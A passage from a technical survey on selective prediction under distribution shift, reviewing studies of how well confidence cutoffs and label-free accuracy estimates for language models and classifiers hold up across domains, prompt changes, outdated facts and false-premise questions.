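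These remedies deal with random error, but an estimate made without target labels can be wrong in the same direction at every cutoff. If the estimated risk is always 10 points too low, testing cutoffs in a fixed order will accept one risky cutoff after another, and collecting more unlabeled inputs will not help. A margin for this error has to come from other domains that have labels. The user can run the whole procedure on each of them, including the scan over cutoffs, and measure how far the actual selective risk at the chosen cutoff exceeds the predicted risk. An accuracy estimator's average error is not enough to set the margin, because an error of 2 points in overall accuracy can become 4 points of selective risk at 50% coverage and 20 points at 10% coverage.

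## How cutoffs have held up when language models change domain

The simplest response to a new domain is to keep the old cutoff. Experiments that do this, or that set the cutoff with labels from a third domain, give the baseline that a label-free method must beat.

Cutoffs carry over well within a single domain. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) studies language models that can abstain partway through their reasoning. When cutoffs were chosen on a random half of a test set to give a target abstention rate, the rate on the other half was within 1.2 percentage points of the target, on average. This result concerns how often a model abstains, not how often its answers are wrong.

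A cutoff can fail on a new domain for two reasons. Right answers may still tend to score higher than wrong ones, but the old cutoff now falls at the wrong point in the ranking, and a different one would meet the target. Or wrong answers may score about as high as right ones, in which case no cutoff can meet the target and still let the model answer a useful share of the inputs.

### Coverage at a fixed accuracy

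In early work on this problem, Kamath and colleagues (2020) trained BERT, a small language model, to answer questions about Wikipedia passages from the SQuAD dataset. They then tested it on an even mix of SQuAD questions and questions from one of five other datasets, such as ones of trivia or news questions.

They also trained a calibrator, a second model that predicts whether an answer is right from the length of the passage, the length of the answer and the five highest probabilities. They trained it on data from SQuAD and a third dataset that was not in the test. The table gives the share of questions that the model could answer using each score at two levels of accuracy.

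| Score | Answered at 80% accuracy | Answered at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Calibrator, SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator, SQuAD and a third dataset | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect ranking | 74.9% | 66.6% |

The calibrator's 56% coverage, against 48% without it, shows that labels from one unfamiliar domain can improve the ranking on another. But Kamath and colleagues define both figures as the largest coverage possible at the desired error rate on the test set, and finding the cutoff that achieves it requires the test labels. A user without those labels might set a cutoff that misses the desired accuracy, giving 65% for example, or one that answers far fewer questions than it could.

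A cutoff chosen on SQuAD alone would probably have been too low, because answers to which the model gave a probability of 0.6 were right about 80% of the time on SQuAD but only 45% of the time on the other datasets. The ranking of answers within each domain was less affected. When the test contained only SQuAD questions or only questions from another dataset, the raw probability did almost as well as the calibrator. It fell further behind when the two were mixed, because the same score then corresponded to different chances of being right.

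### Certified cutoffs under nine shifts

Saeed and colleagues fixed the cutoff first, then measured the error a user would see. They fine-tuned two Qwen3 models, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, on four tasks: news topics, the sentiment of film reviews, yes-or-no questions and science questions. They used two other tasks, a second set of science questions and recognizing emotions in text, as proxies for an unknown shift.

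The nine test domains included bank customers' messages with 77 possible intents, financial tweets with 20 possible topics, and MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. Two others changed the proportions of news topics, one added requests that matched none of the listed intents, and three reordered, reworded or extended the list of options. Each model had three training runs, which gave 27 tests per model. These 27 results are not independent, because the runs share test questions.

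Saeed and colleagues compared the highest probability with a learned score, a logistic regression that predicts errors from the highest probability, its margin over the runner-up, the spread of the probabilities and the number of options. For both scores, they certified one cutoff on pooled labels from the source and proxy tasks, using fixed-order testing with a safety margin.

The next table gives the results for a target error rate of 10%. The third rule certifies the learned score separately on the source and proxy tasks and uses the stricter cutoff. The last rule is a conformal method, which keeps a set of plausible options and answers only when the set contains a single option. Its guarantee limits how often the set omits the right option, but it doesn't limit the selective risk.

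| Model and rule | Tests above 10% | Mean selective risk | Mean coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, highest probability | 15 of 27 | 16.0% | 43.4% |
| 0.6B, learned score | 5 of 27 | 6.4% | 37.9% |
| 0.6B, learned score, stricter cutoff | 3 of 27 | 5.2% | 35.0% |
| 0.6B, conformal sets | 14 of 27 | 24.5% | 53.6% |
| 4B, highest probability | 5 of 27 | 7.7% | 55.5% |
| 4B, learned score | 3 of 27 | 4.8% | 55.8% |
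| 4B, learned score, stricter cutoff | 2 of 27 | 3.6% | 52.0% |
| 4B, conformal sets | 9 of 27 | 12.1% | 73.8% |

The learned score and the highest probability ranked answers about equally well. On the smaller model, the area under the risk-coverage curve, averaged over the nine domains, was 0.228 for the learned score and 0.229 for the highest probability. The learned score did better because of where its single cutoff fell in each domain. Saeed and colleagues suggest that a cutoff on the highest probability does not transfer between tasks with very different numbers of options, whereas the learned score takes that number into account. Labels from other domains were enough to correct most of the error in the cutoff's placement.

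The advantage did not hold on a third model, Phi-4-mini, which Saeed and colleagues did not fine-tune. On that model, the highest probability met the 10% target in all nine tests, while the learned score missed it in two. The stricter cutoff has the best record in the table, but Saeed and colleagues found it while analyzing the results and say it needs confirmation on other shifts.

Violation counts also favor rules that make the model abstain, because a test in which it answers nothing counts as meeting the target. At a target of 5%, some rules had no violations, mostly because no cutoff passed certification and the model abstained on every input. With 60 to 350 answered calibration questions, a cutoff passes at 5% only if the observed error rate is below about 2–3%.

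Some individual results were much worse than the averages. In one training run on MMLU, the smaller model answered 18.2% of the questions using the learned score's cutoff and got 27.3% of those wrong. A version of the system that switches to a stricter cutoff when a shift detector raises an alarm answered 9.2% of the questions and got 9.9% of those wrong. For the larger model, the same switch lowered the error rate only from 16.0% to 12.5%.

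### Cutoffs carried between datasets

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) isolates the effect of a misplaced cutoff. Moon asked 12 versions of open language models to answer short factual questions and then, in a fresh chat, to judge whether each answer was correct. The score was the probability the model assigned to "correct", recalibrated on labeled questions. The system answered only if this recalibrated probability was above 75%.

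Moon fitted the recalibration on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, which covers both popular and obscure subjects. The models answered 29% of the PopQA questions. Each question earned 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.75 for abstaining, and the models averaged 0.066 points per question less than if they had always abstained. This implies that about 52% of their answers were right (0.75 − 0.066/0.29), although each was supposed to have at least a 75% chance of being right.

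In the opposite direction, the cutoff was too strict. With a recalibration fitted on PopQA, the models answered about 11% of the TriviaQA questions and got almost 89% of those right. Recalibration never changes the order of the scores, so in both directions the transfer changed only where the cutoff fell. With labels from both datasets and the same 75% rule, the models answered 17% of a mix of the two and got 82% of those right, so the scores could be used to set a useful cutoff.

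A cutoff can fail when only the prompt changes. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) certified a cutoff at a 10% target for Qwen3-4B on ARC, a set of school science questions. With the same cutoff, the selective risk was 7.3% under the original prompt and 20.3% under a prompt that asked the model to reason step by step. New labels collected with the second prompt brought the risk down to 6.7%, but the model then answered 36.0% of the questions instead of 67.4%.

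Changing only the mix of questions had a milder effect. When the share of hard questions rose from a third to a half, Qwen3-4B exceeded the 10% risk target in 47% of trials, against 11% without a shift. Its mean risk was still 9.9%, so many of these violations must have been small. Questions counted as hard if the model itself had low confidence on them, so part of the failure came from the test's design. When another model's confidence defined difficulty, Qwen3-4B exceeded the target in 31% of trials.

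Cutoffs did worse when the difficulty of the questions changed completely, and how they failed depended on the direction of the change. A cutoff set on easy questions gave an error rate of 23.3% on questions that another model found hard. A cutoff set on hard questions made the model abstain on every easy question, even though it would have answered more than 99% of them correctly.

### Transfers that certified little or nothing

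Salem and colleagues also applied cutoffs set on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions with ten options each, to the easier ARC questions, again with a target error rate of 10%. With these cutoffs, Llama-3.1-8B answered 28.8% of the ARC questions, and Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B answered none. Llama-3.1-8B answered about 70% when its cutoff was set using ARC's own labels.

Salem and colleagues attribute the two zeros to a larger shift in the scores, but their other results suggest a simpler cause. Both models get more than 56% of MMLU-Pro questions wrong, and no cutoff could be certified there for either model, so there was none to transfer. A hard source domain can leave a user without a cutoff even when the target domain is easy.

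The study also shows how many target labels are needed to improve on the old cutoff. With a cutoff set on 50 labeled ARC questions, Llama answered 27.7% of questions, about as many as with the old one. It answered 55.9% with 100 labels and 70.4% with 500. With 25 labels, no cutoff could be shown to meet the 10% error limit, because even 25 right answers out of 25 are compatible with a true error rate of 11.3% at 95% confidence. Reweighting the MMLU-Pro examples to resemble ARC, which requires no target labels, raised coverage from 28.8% to 37.8%, but that figure does not show whether the error rate stayed within 10%.

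The other transfer, from Natural Questions (real search queries) to TriviaQA, produced no usable certified cutoff for any model. Salem and colleagues conclude that the two datasets are incompatible for transfer. But 500 labels from TriviaQA itself did not produce a cutoff either, so the change of domain cannot fully explain the failure. With either set of labels, the models' scores did not separate right from wrong TriviaQA answers well enough to certify a cutoff at 10%.

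Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, carried certified cutoffs between datasets on which the models' overall error was above the target. The cutoffs missed the target on 14 of 16 transfers. Kotte then let the system adjust its cutoff after each answer, using the correct label as feedback, but it still missed the target on 14 of 16 transfers at all seven adjustment speeds tested.

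### Domains where the ranking collapsed

Saeed and colleagues found no good cutoff for the bank messages and financial tweets. After fine-tuning on the source tasks, the smaller model was right on 19.2% of the messages and 38.2% of the tweets. Even among its most confident 5% of answers, 30–60% were wrong, so a cutoff that kept only those answers would still produce at least three times the errors allowed by a 10% error target. With the learned score, the system avoided violations on these domains by answering almost nothing.

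Labels from the new domain did not reliably solve the problem. Saeed and colleagues retrained the models on 300 labeled examples from each new domain, kept an update only if it clearly improved accuracy, and certified new cutoffs on 160 more examples. On the tweets, the smaller model then answered 1.2% of the inputs and got 40% of those wrong. Retraining on the tweets improved the larger model too little, so they discarded that update and only set a new cutoff from tweet labels. That model answered 7.3% of the inputs and got 27.3% of those wrong. These percentages are imprecise because the models gave only 5 and 22 answers, but neither cutoff was useful. On the bank messages, both models abstained on everything. The procedure worked for the requests that might fit none of the listed intents, where the models answered 44.5% and 67.0% with error rates of 4.5% and 3.5%.

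Another test took questions from the source tasks and removed the correct option from each, so every possible answer was wrong. With the learned score, the smaller model still answered about 64% of these questions and the larger one about 83%. Many wrong options scored high enough to pass a cutoff that worked well with the original options.

In *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition under Domain Shift*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested one system in a domain where abstention worked and in another where it did not. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to find the names of people, organizations and places in company filings, then applied it to financial news and to tweets on general topics. They counted a sentence as wrong if it contained any mistake.

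- On filings, 34.3% of sentences were wrong, but fewer than 2% of the most confident 40% were.
- On financial news, 58.8% were wrong, and strict cutoffs reduced this to roughly 15–25%.
- On tweets, about 95% were wrong, and no confidence score identified a large group with few errors.

Zheng and colleagues measured how often a right answer scored higher than a wrong one, where 50% is no better than guessing. For the probability of the model's whole output, which was the model's best score on filings, this figure fell from 84% on filings to 66% on news and 63% on tweets. For the probability of the name alone, it fell less, from 80% to 69% on news and 72% on tweets. For a BERT model they trained on the same filings, it fell from 92% to about 62% on tweets. The score that ranked answers best on filings was therefore not the best one for tweets.

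Scoring confidence by the share of repeated samples that contained the same name failed in a different way. On news and tweets, the names with the highest scores were less reliable than their rank implied. Zheng and colleagues found that the model mislabeled prominent capitalized words as people or organizations in all five samples. Raising the cutoff on such a score keeps these repeated mistakes and discards answers that may be better.

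### Which failures an accuracy estimate could repair

A result from Kotte separates what overall accuracy determines from what the ranking determines. Let E be the overall error rate and α the target, with E above α. For answers that are either right or wrong, the smallest share of inputs on which a system must abstain is

(E − α) / (1 − α) + ordering gap

The first term is the abstention needed even with a perfect ranking, and it follows from the earlier limit on coverage. The ordering gap is the extra abstention caused by wrong answers that score above right ones.

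Kamath and colleagues' model got about 40% of the mixed questions wrong. For 90% accuracy on the answered questions, the first term, the abstention rate with perfect ordering, is 33%. Using the raw probability required abstaining on 79%, so the ordering gap was about 46 percentage points. The calibrator reduced the gap to 37 points. A user who knew the model's overall accuracy exactly could have calculated the 33% but not the ordering gap.

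An accuracy estimate is most useful when it is close to 100%. In Salem and colleagues' test with easy questions, the old cutoff rejected every input, while an estimate near the true accuracy of 99% would have shown that the model could answer everything. An estimate could also have helped with Qwen3-4B on ARC, where no cutoff carried over from MMLU-Pro. The model was right on 87% of the ARC questions, so answering all of them would have missed the 10% error target by only about 3 points.

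At the other extreme, a very low accuracy estimate rules out useful coverage. If the model gets only 5% of the sentences in the tweets right, it could answer at most 5.6% of them at a 10% error rate, even with a perfect ranking.

An accuracy estimate can correct a misplaced cutoff only if the scores rank the answers well and are wrong in a simple way. In Moon's transfer to PopQA, the recalibrated probabilities were too high among the answered questions. If they were also too high on average, a user with a good estimate of overall accuracy could have detected the error and refitted the probabilities to match that estimate. Moon did not test this correction.

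No such adjustment can fix a confidence ranking that no longer separates right answers from wrong ones, and the accuracy estimate may not reveal the problem. After retraining on the other new domains, the larger model in Saeed and colleagues' experiment was right on 69.7% of the financial tweets. A perfect ranking would have let it answer up to 77% of them at a 10% error rate. It answered 7.3%, and more than a quarter of those answers were wrong.

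## Which distribution shifts mislead the estimators without warning

An accuracy estimate can warn a user only if it falls when accuracy falls. Some shifts lower the model's confidence, or the agreement between models, along with its accuracy. The user then knows that the old cutoff is in doubt, but may not know the right one. In a silent failure, accuracy falls while the scores and answers look normal, so the estimate stays high. Many shifts fall between these two cases, lowering confidence by less than accuracy.

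### The right answer changes

In the earlier table of source questions, the model answers 600 of 1,000 questions at a cutoff of 0.8 and gets 570 right. Suppose the same questions come in a year later, and 60 of those 570 answers are now out of date. The model now makes 90 errors instead of 30, so its selective risk rises from 5% to 15%. Its answers and scores have not changed, so average confidence, ATC and the agreement line all still give the old accuracy. A second model helps only if it learned the newer facts.

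In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) tested how confident language models are in outdated answers. They wrote 3,511 questions about facts that change on known dates, such as who heads a government or coaches a team, and put them to six chat models whose training data ended between September 2022 and June 2024. They used AUROC to measure how well various scores separated facts that had changed since training from facts that had not. AUROC is the probability that a score ranks a random case of one kind above a random case of the other, so 0.5 is chance. It was 0.52 for token probability, 0.53 for the entropy of the next token, and 0.54 for semantic entropy, which measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning.

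Model confidence was somewhat lower for outdated answers than for correct ones. Average entropy was 1.12 for correct answers about unchanged facts, 1.99 for outdated answers and 2.93 for invented ones. But a cutoff at the 80th percentile of entropy still let through 55% of outdated answers, with rates from 37% for Llama-3.1 to 72% for Qwen-2.5. About 31% of the outdated answers had lower entropy than the median correct answer. A cutoff strict enough to reject all of those would also reject more than half of the correct answers.

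Elbadry and colleagues trained a probe on examples of changed and unchanged facts, and it did much better, with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.95 on facts outside its training data. They conclude that the probe detects competition between possible answers, such as several past holders of a post, rather than staleness itself. Training it requires a record of which facts have changed, and they tested it on only four kinds of fact.

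Some models give an outdated answer even though they have also learned the newer one. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, studied 8,746 changes of office with four models that had no chat training. Of the cases where a model could produce the newer name, 4% to 10% were conflicts of this kind. Starting the question with a date brought out the newer name in 61% to 81% of the conflicts. A probe meant to detect the conflicts had an AUROC of only 0.47 to 0.66. Elbadry and colleagues got a better result with a probe for facts that changed after training. The two results are compatible, but the difference suggests that a probe for one kind of outdated answer may miss another.

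A new labeling rule can have the same effect in classification. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a target domain where random noise corrupts the labels independently of the inputs. If the model was perfect before and the noise changes 10% of the labels, every answer has a 10% chance of being wrong. Selective risk is 10% at every cutoff, so the user cannot reach a 5% target by abstaining more.

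### The class proportions change

Suppose a model sorts messages into "urgent" and "routine" and is right on 90% of each class. In the source domain, 500 of 1,000 messages are urgent. The model labels 500 messages urgent, and 50 of those labels (10%) are wrong. In the target domain, only 100 of 1,000 messages are urgent. The model correctly labels 90 of them urgent but also labels 90 routine messages urgent, so half of its 180 "urgent" labels are wrong.

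Overall accuracy is still 90%. If the model's confidence is 0.92 in its "urgent" answers and 0.88 in its "routine" ones, its average confidence on the target is 88.7%, close to the true accuracy. But a cutoff of 0.9 accepts only the "urgent" answers, whose error rate has risen from 10% to 50%. Mean confidence above the cutoff still implies an error rate of 8%. As in the earlier example with two inputs, an accurate estimate of overall accuracy gives no sign that the cutoff is bad.

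The unlabeled data show signs of the change. The share of "urgent" answers falls from 50% to 18%, and a second model with the same accuracy and independent errors would disagree with half of the "urgent" answers, compared with 18% on the source. If the user knows that only the class proportions have changed, the earlier reweighting method gives the correct selective risk of 50%. Estimating the new proportions is a well-studied problem. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) describes two main approaches, one based on how often the model confuses each pair of classes and one that re-estimates the proportions repeatedly. It adds a third that was more accurate than the second on two small image datasets.

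The same sign had the opposite cause in the radar study by Zang and colleagues, where the true class proportions barely changed but the proportions the detectors predicted drifted away from them. The estimation error of average confidence grew with this drift, while that of optimal transport stayed mostly below 10 points and showed no such trend. The true error rate can't be smaller than the drift, but as the number of classes rose, many of the error rates predicted by average confidence and ATC were less than half of it.

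A user who sees the mix of the model's answers change therefore has to decide whether the mix of correct answers has changed or the model is making different errors. Optimal transport was accurate for the radar detectors, but it would estimate 64% accuracy for the messages, when the true figure is 90%.

### A population change and a data fault occur together

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) examines a similar ambiguity in business data, using the example of a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music streaming service. If recorded listening falls, customers may be listening less, which makes them more likely to leave. Or the software may have failed to match some customers to their listening records and entered zeros, even though their behavior hasn't changed.

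They simulated both causes and compared three estimates of the model's F1, which combines precision and recall. The first assumes that F1 has not changed. The second assumes covariate shift and reweights labeled source examples to match the target inputs. The third uses optimal transport to pair each target input with a labeled source example and gives the input that example's label, which suits a recording fault. The table gives each estimate's average error in F1 points.

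| Cause of the shift | No change assumed | Reweighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers listen less | 12 | 1 | 41 |
| Records fail to match | 9 | 16 | 5 |
| Both | 6 | 11 | 36 |

Each method works well for the cause it assumes but does worse than no correction for the other cause. When both causes were present, assuming no change was most accurate. A cutoff based on reweighted source errors would have the same problem.

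Leest and colleagues reduce the error by using the software's logs, which record events such as failed matches. They reproduce the fault on the labeled source data and then reweight for the population change. With missing data on the subscriber model, the average error in estimated accuracy was 3.0 points, compared with 4.9 for reweighting alone and 6.3 for optimal transport. They assumed in this test that the user had identified every fault. In a twelve-week illustration, the combined estimate still missed a sharp drop in performance in week 8, when the share of customers leaving nearly doubled from the week before. The labels that would have revealed the drop take 37 days to arrive.

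### New subpopulations appear within known classes

A classifier may learn the class "dog" from some breeds and then have to recognize others. The BREEDS benchmark creates this situation by merging ImageNet's classes into broader ones and using different original classes for training and testing. Garg and colleagues tested the estimators on four such datasets, with both clean and corrupted images. Each cell of the table gives the average error after temperature scaling, in percentage points, first on familiar subpopulations and then on new ones.

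| Dataset | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | Disagreement | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 10.88 → 21.64 | 10.47 → 21.22 | 10.71 → 20.61 | 4.19 → 6.63 |
| Entity-30 | 14.30 → 26.27 | 13.46 → 25.42 | 12.92 → 23.16 | 7.64 → 10.57 |
| Living-17 | 10.46 → 26.11 | 10.14 → 25.73 | 9.87 → 23.53 | 4.21 → 11.39 |
| Nonliving-26 | 16.14 → 29.87 | 15.58 → 29.31 | 16.63 → 29.56 | 10.26 → 18.26 |

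New subpopulations added about 10 to 16 points to the error of the first three methods and 2 to 8 points to ATC's. ATC was still the most accurate in every row. The table does not show whether the estimates were too high or too low.

Fitting an estimator on familiar subpopulations only partly corrects the problem. Garg and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts accuracy from difference of confidences on familiar subpopulations, then applied it to new ones. On Living-17, this reduced the estimation error from 24.3 points to 13.7, compared with 10.1 for ATC using the highest probability. On Nonliving-26, it reduced the error from 29.9 to 18.1, slightly better than ATC's 19.4. The regression was only partly valid on the new subpopulations because confidence and accuracy were related differently there.

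An error of 18 points would ruin any cutoff calculated from the estimate. The agreement line may not help either, because Baek and colleagues found no clear line for tissue images from a new hospital.

### A shortcut stops working

The spurious feature in the earlier toy model, worth +1 or −1, is a shortcut. The reliable feature had a size between 0.2 and 2.2. Suppose the classifier now gives the shortcut three times as much weight as the reliable feature. It is then right with confidence between 0.96 and 0.99 when the two features agree, and wrong with confidence between 0.69 and 0.94 when they conflict.

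Accuracy is 90% on the source because the features agree 90% of the time. It falls to 50% on a target where they agree half the time. Average confidence estimates the target accuracy at 91%, and difference of confidences estimates it at 84%. ATC estimates exactly 50%, because its threshold separates the examples where the features agree from those where they conflict. ATC's estimate would be right even if the link reversed and the features always conflicted.

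A user aiming for 5% selective risk would have set the cutoff on the source domain at a confidence of about 0.86. On the target domain, the model answers 74% of inputs at this cutoff, with a selective risk of 32%. Mean confidence above the cutoff predicts a risk of 4%, while ATC with its threshold refitted to the answered inputs correctly predicts 32%. In a simulation by Garg and colleagues, ATC also tracked accuracy as the link weakened, but average confidence, difference of confidences and disagreement did not.

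However, a classifier that uses only the shortcut gives every input in the toy model the same confidence, so its scores don't change when the link between the shortcut and the label breaks. Other models that learned the same shortcut would agree with it, so none of these estimators would detect the failure.

Real models probably fall between these two cases. In *Right Regions, Wrong Labels*, Achara, Yahathugoda and colleagues (2026) studied image segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel. They trained models on images where the type of object and the scene went together, then broke the link. The stronger the link had been, the more often the models outlined an object well but labeled it as another plausible object. A score that uses no labels, based on the model's uncertainty about the object's identity, flagged some of the images where this error was likely.

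### The reliable feature covers a narrower range

ATC can fail in the same toy model if the reliable feature changes too. Garg and colleagues show that it overestimates accuracy when the upper end of that feature's range shrinks on the target. In the original version, z is the sum of the two features and ATC's threshold is at |z| = 0.4. If the features agree half the time, ATC correctly estimates an accuracy of 80%.

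Now let the size of the reliable feature range from 0.2 to 1.2 instead of 0.2 to 2.2.

- When the features agree, |z| is at least 1.2, and every answer is right and above the threshold.
- When they conflict, the answer is wrong if the reliable feature is below 1, which now happens 80% of the time.
- The score falls below the threshold only if the reliable feature is above 0.6, which happens in 60% of the conflicts.

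The true error rate is 40% (half of 80%), but ATC predicts 30% (half of 60%), so it estimates accuracy at 70% when the true figure is 60%. Average confidence gives an estimate of 71%, and difference of confidences gives 81%. Narrowing the range removed more of the right answers below the threshold than of the wrong answers above it, so ATC's two kinds of mistake no longer cancel out.

The effect on the cutoff is larger. With a cutoff at |z| = 0.4, the model answers 70% of the inputs, and its wrong answers make up 20% of all inputs, so the selective risk is 28.6%. The refitted version of ATC predicts only 14.3%. The drop in both confidence and estimated accuracy gives the user a warning, but it understates the damage.

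Whether ATC overestimates or underestimates the error rate depends on which end of the range disappears. If the feature ranged from 1.2 to 2.2, the model would make no errors, but ATC would still predict an error rate of 10%.

### The scores change but accuracy does not

A different prompt or writing style in the new domain, or a provider's update to the model, can move the scores without changing how many answers are right. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, isolated the effect of the prompt by keeping each answer and its correctness fixed and changing only the text before the answer when they measured its token probability. Across five language models and four datasets, the average score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the original prompt, which had produced the answer and asked for the model's confidence.

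A user who took the average score as the accuracy would get 15% with one prompt and 73% with the other, for identical answers. An ATC threshold fitted with one prompt would also be badly wrong with the other. Temperature scaling could not undo the difference, because the ranking of the answers changed too, and the AUROC for separating right from wrong answers rose from 0.568 to 0.757. Most of the change came from the instruction in the prompt. Disagreement between models would stay the same, because the answers do not change.

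A cutoff is least safe when scores rise. If every score in the table of source questions rose above 0.8, the system would answer all 1,000 questions and its selective risk would increase from 5% to 20%, even though the model's accuracy had not changed. If the scores fell, the system would refuse questions needlessly.

A model's stated confidence also depends on how the user asks for it. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a rating from 0 to 100, a choice of five verbal labels, and a decision to answer or pass, and found correlations of only −0.07 to 0.25 between them. The numerical rating was 90 or higher in 87% of cases. In about a quarter of those cases, the model still passed under a scoring rule that rewards answering whenever the chance of being right is above two thirds.

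*Look It Up* (2025) provides some contrary evidence. It slightly reworded the request for a score between 0 and 1, and scores from the two wordings had correlations of 0.84 to 0.88 for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet. But that was a much smaller change, tested on 100 questions, and the average score can change even when the correlation is high. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026), criticism, approval and irrelevant remarks in the prompt all raised stated confidence and weakened its relation to the model's internal probabilities.

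Post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant, usually makes confidence scores too high. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) concludes that instruction tuning and learning from human ratings harm calibration even when they improve accuracy. According to *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), one reason is that the reward models used in this training often give higher rewards to confident answers, whether or not they are right.

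The choice of reward affects calibration. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) trained small models with several reward schemes. Rewarding only correct answers produced the most overconfident models, while schemes that also scored the stated confidence against the outcome produced well-calibrated ones. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained one Qwen3 model on the same data in three ways. Supervised fine-tuning restored good calibration, whereas reinforcement learning raised accuracy but did not repair the confidence scores.

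The meaning of a confidence score can even change within one answer. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) measured confidence at different points in a model's written reasoning. In models trained by a form of distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another, confidence was informative early on, but later it could be higher for wrong answers than for right ones.

Users can avoid much of this problem by rescoring their labeled source examples and refitting the threshold and cutoff whenever the prompt or the model changes. Rescoring doesn't help if the new style occurs only in the target domain, as when a group of people there writes in a more approving tone.

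### The questions have no correct answer

Some questions rest on a false premise, so any answer that accepts the premise is wrong. Others leave out information the answer depends on, so a model can be right only by luck. Suppose 200 of 1,000 target questions have false premises and the model is as confident on them as on the rest. A cutoff that answered 60% of questions with a 5% error rate before the shift now lets through 480 sound questions, with 24 errors, and 120 questions with false premises. The selective risk rises to 24%, but the distribution of scores doesn't change.

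Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, tested five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters on 1,000 real questions from a Reddit forum, half of which contained a false premise. Raw confidence separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.49 to 0.58, close to chance. Asking the models directly whether the premise was sound raised this to at most 0.67. Probes on internal activations reached 0.69 to 0.78 but needed labeled examples of false premises.

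The results were different on SelfAware, a benchmark whose unanswerable questions are often philosophical. Confidence again separated answerable from unanswerable questions poorly, but mainly because the models got most of the answerable ones wrong too. Their confidence on unanswerable questions was about as low as on questions they got wrong, so an estimator such as ATC might correctly count many of the unanswerable questions as errors. When Wagner asked about invented countries, confidence gave a clear warning, separating them from real ones with an AUROC of 0.90.

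Models also differ in how often they accept a false premise. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a language model that runs on users' devices. The model answered 69% of 110 questions with false premises, 43 percentage points more than a comparable Gemma model and 56 more than a Llama model. On ordinary factual questions, its confidence was near 100% almost regardless of its accuracy, so a confidence cutoff would remove few errors on either kind of question.

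Models also rarely acknowledge that a question is missing information. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models answered 471 questions that did not say what they referred to, and stated an assumption or noted the gap in only 5.7% of cases. They were wrong 52% of the time and hedged 27% of those wrong answers, about the same as the 22% for wrong answers to fully specified questions.

Models can state higher confidence in fabricated answers than in correct ones. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) found this in models from four families, with an AUROC of 0.28 to 0.36, which is worse than chance. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) also found the highest confidence on hallucinated answers, both before and after the model reasoned about the question. With such a score, a stricter cutoff would tend to remove correct answers first and raise the selective risk.

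Disagreement between models may work better here, since two models that make up an answer may make up different ones. It fails when both give the same plausible answer based on the premise, or when they have to choose from a fixed list.

### How each shift affects each type of estimator

In the table, "high" means the estimated accuracy is higher than the true accuracy. E marks cells based on an experiment with the estimator or the scores it uses, and A marks cells based on an argument, a worked example or a toy model. A dash means neither kind of evidence is available.

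| Shift | Warning in the unlabeled data | One model's confidence | Disagreement | Agreement line | Stated assumption or bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer changes | None, or weak | High (E) | High, unless the other model is newer (A) | High (A) | Error bound can be too low (A) |
| Class proportions change | Mix of answers changes | Can be right overall while the cutoff fails (A) | Reveals the errors if they are independent (A) | – | Right if the user assumes label shift (A) |
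| Answers drift, class proportions do not | Mix of answers changes | High (E) | – | – | Optimal transport accurate (E) |
| Population change and data fault | Inputs change, cause unclear | – | – | – | Wrong if the user assumes the wrong cause (E) |
| New subpopulations | Partial | Off by 7–30 points (E) | Off by 21–30 points (E) | No clear line at a new hospital (E) | Depends on what the critic can detect (A) |
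| Shortcut fails, model also uses a reliable feature | Scores fall | ATC right, others high (A) | High (A) | – | – |
| Shortcut fails, model uses nothing else | None in scores or answers | High (A) | High (A) | High (A) | Depends on what the critic can detect (A) |
| Reliable feature loses its upper range | Scores fall too little | High (A) | – | – | – |
| Scores change, accuracy does not | Misleading | High or low (E) | Unaffected (A) | Unaffected (A) | Dis² bound still holds but may loosen (A) |
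| No correct answer | None for many false premises | High (E) | High if the models give the same answer (A) | High if the models give the same answer (A) | Error bound can be too low (A) |

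## Whether checks without labels can catch a bad estimate

Researchers disagree about whether unlabeled data can show that an accuracy estimate is wrong. Baek and colleagues argue that agreement-on-the-line includes a "sanity check", because the user knows not to trust the estimate if the models' agreement rates do not fall on a line. Rosenfeld and Garg, however, list it among the methods that are accurate on average but do not show how good any single prediction is.

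Garg and colleagues' impossibility result supports the skeptics. A check without labels uses the same data and models as the estimate, so it can't distinguish two target domains that differ only in their right answers. Supporters can reply that most real shifts that spoil an estimate also change something the user can measure, a claim that experiments can test.

### Whether agreement falls on a line

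The check uses R², the share of the variation in target agreement that the fitted line explains. If every pair of models lies exactly on the line, R² is 1. Baek and colleagues call a fit strong at 0.95 or above and weak at 0.75 or below, but they chose these limits only to describe their eight main shifts.

The table compares the two domains that fail the check with two that pass it. Errors are in percentage points.

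| Target domain | R², accuracy | R², agreement | ALine-D error | ATC error | Average confidence error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue images, new hospital (Camelyon17) | 0.26 | 0.23 | 5.47 | 11.93 | 13.30 |
| Wildlife photographs, new cameras (iWildCam) | 0.74 | 0.42 | 4.95 | 12.12 | 4.46 |
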